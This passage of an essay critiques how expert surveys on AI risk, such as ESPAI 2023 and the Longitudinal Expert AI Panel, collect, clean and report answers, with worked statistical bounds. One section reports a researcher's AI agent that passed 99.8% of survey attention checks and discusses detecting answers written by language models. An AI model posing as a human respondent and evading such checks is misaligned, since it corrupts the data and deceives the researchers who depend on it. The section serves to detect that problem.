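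Letting experts revise their answers after seeing their colleagues' doesn't remove a bias they all share. The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so partition dependence would pull each answer toward 20. The two highest averages for "catastrophic" were 21.5% and 21.0%, and every risk got at least 5% even with mitigations. The experts may well have believed these numbers. But if the format raised them, seeing similar answers from colleagues would have made them look more reasonable.

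### A standing panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, with 339 experts in its first three waves. About once a month, the same experts answer five or six questions about AI and explain their reasoning in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. The true figure is probably higher, because the timer stopped whenever people left the page, even to look something up.

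Each question comes with background information, past data where available and detailed rules for deciding what happened. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey and, unlike ESPAI, offers prizes for accurate forecasts and good explanations.

The background information can itself mislead respondents. When the panel forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030, the survey gave the current share as 2%. A later version of the same research estimated it at 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median forecast was 18%, nine times the figure the experts had seen, and ninefold growth from 4.1% would give 37%.

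More effort hasn't produced agreement either. On that question, a quarter of the experts answered 9% or less and another quarter 30% or more. More effort also doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts predicted in spring 2026 how long a task, measured by the time it takes a person, AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. By May 8, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

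The panel's main advantage for studying unfamiliarity is that the same people answer repeatedly. With three or more answers from each person, the institute could apply Converse's test to see whether views drift gradually or change at random. The disadvantage is that panelists learn. Someone who has forecast AI progress every month for a year can no longer represent researchers who are unfamiliar with the subject.

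### Trading numbers for time

| | People | Time | Share who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | About 16 minutes | 15% |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 339 experts | 44 minutes or more a month | About 7% of the lists used for recruitment |
| Delphi study | 272, of whom 214 finished | Three rounds in three months | 20% of tracked invitations |
| Persuasion tournament | 169 | Four months | Not comparable |

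(The 7% is for the 280 panelists who came from lists of about 4,000 people. Others joined through recommendations.)

A typical ESPAI respondent spent less than a minute on each number. Panelists spent about eight minutes per question, although most questions required several numbers and an explanation. The extra time isn't especially expensive. The panel's basic fee is about $230 an hour, compared with $190 for ESPAI, and paying 339 people for one survey costs less than half as much as paying 2,778 people $50 each.

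The loss of precision is also tolerable. If 40% of researchers hold some view, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points with 2,778 people and 2.7 with 339. A rough measure of the total error is

√(bias² + standard error²)

Suppose unfamiliarity biases the large survey by 5 points and the panel by 2. Their total errors would then be 5.1 and 3.3 points, so the panel would be more accurate despite having an eighth as many people.

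The serious drawback is that the people who agreed to take part differed from those invited. Among the panel's respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% of respondents worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. This difference could matter a lot. If, hypothetically, 80% of people with ties to effective altruism and 40% of everyone else put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, raising the first group's share from 14% to 28% would increase the overall share giving that answer by almost 6 points, more than enough to cancel the panel's advantage.

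Murphy and colleagues gave respondents with ties to effective altruism less weight and found that their results hardly changed. That is encouraging, but the first three waves were about AI's progress and adoption, where those ties may matter less than they would for extinction. Weighting also can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as enjoying arguments about the future.

Longer surveys may lose busy people too. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her ESPAI invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspects such surveys attract junior researchers. The panel's respondents were nearly as experienced as the people invited, averaging 12 years compared with 14, perhaps because the pay was good and the team had set out to recruit prominent people.

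A team could avoid much of the trade-off by recruiting people for the long study from among the short study's respondents. It might pick 1,000 of ESPAI's respondents at random and offer them a briefing and several hours of paid discussion. If 300 accepted, the team could compare their original answers with those of the 700 who declined, and some of the remaining 1,778 could answer the main questions again as a control group. The team would have to link each person's answers across the two surveys. A promise of anonymity makes this harder, but a code that respondents choose for themselves would be enough.

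## Checking the data and reporting the results

After collecting responses, a survey team can look for answers that people gave without much thought. No single check identifies a non-attitude, because every sign of one also has another possible explanation.

| Sign | How to look for it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Illogical sequence | Find people whose probability of a milestone falls as the years pass | They misread one question |
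| Identical answers down a list | Count people who give every item the same answer | The items seem alike to them |
| Heaping on round numbers | Count answers of exactly 5%, 10% and 50% | Considered estimates are often round too |
| Very short time | Compare the time spent on a page with the number of words on it | They already had a view |
| Instability | Ask the same people again some weeks later | They learned something in between |

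Grace and colleagues checked ESPAI 2023 for illogical sequences but do not describe checking for the other four signs. Some of those checks are still possible with the public data.

Identical answers are easiest to interpret when the items differ a lot. Each respondent forecast four tasks drawn at random from 39. Researchers gave 33 of them at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, so similar forecasts for four tasks may be sincere. But someone who gave the same three numbers for a simple sorting program and a famous unsolved problem in mathematics almost certainly didn't consider either.

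Speed is harder to judge. Someone might enter an estimate of extinction risk in three seconds because they settled on it long ago or because they don't care. Speed is more informative on pages with a lot to read. In a 2014 paper on web surveys, Chan Zhang and Frederick Conrad counted an answer as too fast if it took less than 0.3 seconds per word of the question. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces a summary of Stuart Russell's argument, about 170 words long, that about half the respondents saw. By Zhang and Conrad's rule, anyone who moved on in under 50 seconds had not read it properly, unless they already knew the argument.

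Total time is a poor measure in ESPAI because random assignment gave some people more questions than others. A team should compare each respondent's time with the times of others who saw the same pages.

A team could measure instability by asking a few hundred respondents the extinction question again a month later. Suppose people with a view always answer on the same side of 10%, and people without one are equally likely to answer on either side each time. If a share *d* have no view, the share who stay on the same side will be 1 − *d*/2. Agreement of 85% would imply a *d* of 30%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points for 300 people. The true share would probably be higher, because someone without a view who types 5% by default may well do so again.

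ESPAI 2023 contains a rough version of this test, because everyone answered two questions about extinction-level outcomes. The mean was about 7 points higher on the first single-number question than on the five-outcome question. At least 7% of people must have given a higher number on the single-number question, because no answer can rise by more than 100 points. The true share must be much larger, since few can have gone from 0% to 100%. The different wording may explain some of these changes, but someone who put 2% on extremely bad outcomes and 40% on extinction or disempowerment probably had no stable estimate of either.

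### What AI Impacts removed

The milestone questions in ESPAI 2023 produced 17,793 sets of answers from 2,752 people. Grace and colleagues discarded 555 sets, from 206 people, because the probabilities fell over time. A milestone can't be 50% likely within 10 years and only 30% likely within 20. They discarded another 568 sets as incomplete and 116 because a year or a probability wasn't a number.

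They also discarded 117 sets, from 67 people, in which the three probabilities added up to 100%. These people had apparently divided 100% among three periods. Someone who writes 20%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 50 years may mean a 20% chance of the milestone in the first decade, a 30% chance in the second and a 50% chance after that. But the same numbers are also a sensible cumulative forecast, so the team removed them only if the person had given falling probabilities in answer to another question.

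Another passage in the same paper reports 196 people with falling probabilities, only 7 of whom gave answers adding up to 100. The team may have recounted for the journal version and left an older passage in place. The difference between 206 and 196 is trivial, but 67 and 7 suggest different rates of misunderstanding.

The removals may also have pushed the forecasts slightly later. Some people may have split 100% across the three periods instead of giving cumulative probabilities. Someone who did this and expected the milestone soon would write something like 50%, 30% and 20%, which the rule deletes because the numbers fall. Someone who expected it later would write 20%, 30% and 50%, which stays in the data unless they gave falling probabilities elsewhere. The software then reads this as a 30% chance within 20 years, when the person meant 50%. Both errors make the milestone look later, and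 they affect only the fixed-years format, which already gives the later dates. The public data would show how common this was. If sets adding up to exactly 100 are much more frequent than sets adding up to 95 or 105, the excess probably comes from people splitting 100% across the periods, though the use of round numbers will account for some of it.

Altogether, the team discarded about 7.6% of the milestone answers in 2023, compared with 4.2% in 2022. One possible reason is that the survey's completion rate rose from 73% to 95%. A high completion rate is good for representativeness, but some of the people who would have given up in 2022 may have stayed in 2023 and answered carelessly.

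### Bad answers and the people who gave them

When a respondent gave a bad answer, Grace and colleagues usually removed that answer and kept the rest. The 206 people who gave falling probabilities did so on about 2.7 milestone questions each, out of an average of 6.5 per person. Even after the second rule, roughly half of their milestone answers stayed in the data. Their answers about extinction apparently stayed too, as the team discarded only two impossible numbers there.

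It is often right to treat a mistake as a problem with the question, since a careful person can misread an unfamiliar format and still answer a simple question well. But if the mistake came from haste, the same person's other answers are suspect too, and a hasty answer of "5%" doesn't look wrong. The fairest solution is to publish each main result twice, with and without the people who made such errors. It would also be useful to compare error rates between people who had thought little about the subject and people who had thought a lot. With the group sizes in ESPAI 2023, a difference of about 3 percentage points would be distinguishable from chance.

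Other mistakes can't be spotted because the answers fall within the allowed range. ESPAI asked respondents how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with only half as much of some input, such as funding or researchers' effort. Far more people answered 0% or 100% than the team expected, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood. An answer of 100% literally means that halving the input would have stopped all progress, but some people may have meant that progress would have continued at 100% of its actual speed. The team kept all these answers because it couldn't tell which were mistakes.

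Data cleaning also involves many small decisions that readers should be able to see. In 2023 the team recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years and "<20" as 20. When people typed a calendar year instead of a number of years, it converted the answer, so 2033 became 10. These choices seem sensible, and the team reports that the exact value for "never" made no difference to its analysis, although it would greatly distort a simple average of the years.

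### How far invented answers could move the result

A team that can't identify the people without a view can still calculate how much damage they could have done. Suppose that a share *d* of respondents had no view, and that a share *r* of them answered 10% or more. If *q* is the share answering 10% or more among people who did have a view, the survey will observe

*p* = (1 − *d*)*q* + *dr*

Rearranging this gives *q* = (*p* − *dr*) ÷ (1 − *d*). Nobody knows *r*, but it must lie between 0 and 1, which puts limits on *q*.

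On the first single-number extinction question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more (*p*). If 30% of respondents had no view (*d*) and all of them answered 10% or more, the share of the remaining respondents who did so (*q*) is (0.47 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70, or about 24%. If none of those without a view answered 10% or more, *q* is 0.47 ÷ 0.70, or about 67%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *d*.

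| Who is assumed to have had no view | *d* | Range for *q* |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave falling probabilities | 7.5% | 43% to 51% |
| People who had thought "a little" or "very little" | 23% | 31% to 61% |
| Illustrative figure | 30% | 24% to 67% |
| Everyone who had thought less than "a lot" | 59% | 0% to 100% |

In the last row, the survey's result places no limit at all on what people with a view believe.

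The share of *all* respondents who really believed that the risk was at least 10% is (1 − *d*)*q*. With *d* at 30%, it lies between 17% and 47%. It can't exceed 47%, because everyone who held the belief presumably reported it. This share is the better number for claims about how widespread concern is in the field.

These limits are worst cases, and the evidence on prior thought makes the extremes unlikely. On the five-outcome question, 38% of all respondents answered 10% or more. Grace and colleagues report that 34% of those who had thought little about social impacts gave a probability "greater than 10%", which probably includes answers of exactly 10%. If it does, and if people without a view answered as that group did, *q* is (0.38 − 0.23 × 0.34) ÷ 0.77, or about 39%, almost the same as the published 38%. The limits are still useful, because how much people say they have thought about social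 impacts is only a rough guide to whether they had a view on extinction.

The 5% median needs a separate calculation, since it depends on the order of the answers. Suppose again that 30% had no view. If they gave the lowest answers in the sample, removing them leaves the top 70%, whose median is the original 65th percentile. If they gave the highest answers, the median of the rest is the original 35th percentile. In general, the new median lies between the percentiles

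(1 − *d*) ÷ 2 and (1 + *d*) ÷ 2

On the first single-number question, the 65th percentile was between 10% and 24%, and the 35th was 5% or less. The median among people with a view could therefore have been more than double the published figure, or close to zero.

AI Impacts used the same reasoning to show that people who dropped out could not have changed the result. Even if the least concerned 5% never reached the end and another 5% skipped the question, the true median would be the current 45th percentile, which is still 5%. Removing the highest 10% of answers would therefore also leave the median at 5%. But across the three extinction questions, a little under 47% of people answered 10% or more, so removing only about the lowest 7% of answers would raise the median to 10%.

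It is more realistic to assume that people without a view enter a small number that sounds reasonable. On the five-outcome question, 20% of respondents gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5% but less than 10%. If none of them had a view, excluding them would lower the median to just below 5% but raise the share answering 10% or more from 38% to about 48%. Including their answers would therefore have made the typical researcher look slightly more worried and serious concern look less common.

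### Answers from language models

All these checks assume that a person gave the answer. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported that about a third of the people they surveyed on an online research platform had used a language model to help with open-ended questions. They also found that model-written answers were more alike and more positive than answers people had written before ChatGPT. Later that year, the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent he had built to complete online surveys. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, questions meant to catch people who aren't reading.

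Both studies are about paid surveys open to the general public. Impostors are much less likely in an expert survey that sends private links to published authors, but an invited researcher could still have an AI agent fill in the questionnaire and then collect the $50. Grace and colleagues describe no check for language-model use in ESPAI 2023. The risk was probably small then, since most questions required only a number or a tick, and asking a chatbot would have taken longer than guessing. It is greater in later surveys, especially those that pay for written explanations.

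On a question about extinction, answers borrowed from chatbots could carry the result of one survey round into the next. Language models learn from text that includes a great deal of coverage of the 5% result, so a respondent who has no view and asks a chatbot for a reasonable number could end up repeating that figure. The survey's results would then look misleadingly stable over time.

Respondents can reasonably use a language model to look up last year's figures before making their own forecast, but if they copy the model's forecast, their answer doesn't report their own belief. Survey designers can ask about both uses at the end, after promising that the answer won't affect payment. They can also record whether respondents paste text into the answer boxes.

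Another check is to give the questionnaire to several popular chatbots and compare their answers with the respondents'. This works best on questions that people answer in many ways. ESPAI asks some respondents to name an occupation that will be among the last to be automated. In 2023, 91 answers fell under computing and mathematics, 77 under science, 56 under healthcare, 49 under management and 39 under arts, entertainment and sports. If most respondents in a later round named the one or two jobs that chatbots usually name, the team would have good reason to suspect those respondents' other answers.

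### How results change when people report them

A median of 5% means half of the respondents answered 5% or more. This is easy to misreport as "5% of researchers expect AI to wipe out humanity". If a hundred researchers all put the risk at 5%, the median is 5%, but none of them expects extinction. Scientific American avoided the mistake by reporting that half of respondents gave a probability of 5% or more.

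The mean and the median are just as easy to confuse. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) called 5% the "mean prediction" for two of the extinction questions. It was the median for both, and the means were 16.2% and 14.4%. The error understated the means by about two-thirds, so reporting errors don't always exaggerate the danger.

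Felton quoted the full phrase about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Many headlines shortened it to wiping out humanity, which leaves out the disempowerment that some respondents probably had in mind when they gave their estimates.

Some errors come from the survey team. Grace and colleagues write that between 41% and 51% of respondents gave "a greater than 10% chance" of extinction or disempowerment, but their chart shows the same figures for answers of 10% or higher. The difference could be large because many people choose round numbers. If 10% of respondents typed exactly 10, the share above 10% would be 10 percentage points lower than reported. Felton quoted the incorrectly worded sentence.

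On its results page, AI Impacts reports that 5% of respondents thought it "very unlikely" that users will know the true reasons for AI systems' choices in 2028, but the figure in the paper is 26%. Anyone who added up the five percentages on the page would have caught the mistake, because they total 80%.

A summary can also mislead without containing an error. Grace and colleagues note that a majority of respondents (53%) rated the argument for a rapid acceleration of AI progress as "quite likely" (9%), "likely" (20%) or "about even chance" (24%) to be correct. But another 24% called it unlikely and 23% quite unlikely, so one could equally report that 71% rated its chances as even or worse. Both majorities depend on the respondents who chose "about even chance", who may include many people without a view.

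The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel had a subtler problem with a question about three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for reality. Their average prediction for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute first reported as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

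A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability *x*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and a share *b* to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

*xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*

If she expects the panel to be right nine times out of ten, with *a* at 90% and *b* at 10%, an answer of 23% implies that *x* is about 16%. If she thinks many panelists will fail to recognize rapid progress, with *a* at 60% and *b* at 5%, the same answer implies that *x* is about 33%. It implies that *x* is 23% only if she expects the whole panel to agree on what happened.

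Readers noticed the problem in November 2025 by comparing the report with the wording of the question. In the corrected version, the institute reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This is accurate but much harder to understand, which is a good reason to ask for the probability directly when researchers want to know it.

### What a survey report should publish

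The institute's correction was possible because it had published its questions. A report should give the exact wording of each one, including the answer options, the definitions, the order of the pages and which respondents saw which version. It should also include:

- **The whole distribution of answers.** For extinction, this means at least the shares answering 0%, up to 1%, up to 5%, up to 10% and up to 50%, with the number of people who chose each popular round figure. Readers can then see how many answers sit at the median.
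- **Results by familiarity and version together.** Grace and colleagues publish the extinction results by version and by prior thought, but not by both at once. The combined table would show whether wording had a larger effect on people who had thought little.
- **Everyone who gave no answer.** Skips, don't-know answers and objections to the question should appear separately, as shares of all the people who saw it.
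- **Every exclusion, with its reason.** AI Impacts criticizes O'Donovan and colleagues for apparently leaving out 20% of completed surveys. An exclusion of that size can be harmless or serious, depending on the reason for it.

For forecasts of dates, Adamczewski recommends reporting two points on the probability curve instead of only the median year. For example, a report could say that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably (80%) will be by 2103. He also offers a shorter version, that experts think it "most likely" between those years. The longer version is better because the shorter one doesn't show that the range covers only 60% of the probability.

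AI Impacts has already published its full questionnaire and the anonymized answers, and it registered its analysis plan before the 2023 survey. Registration is especially valuable for exclusion rules, since a team that has seen the results could choose the rule that gives the answer it likes. Survey teams should release the answers from both before and after cleaning, so that others can try different rules. They would have to remove details that could identify someone, such as an unusual combination of country, specialty and citation count, but could publish these in broad groups instead.

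Journalists will mostly quote one sentence, so the team should write it and put it in the abstract. For ESPAI 2023 it might read, "Half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, though most said they had not thought enough about the social impacts of such AI to have their own views."
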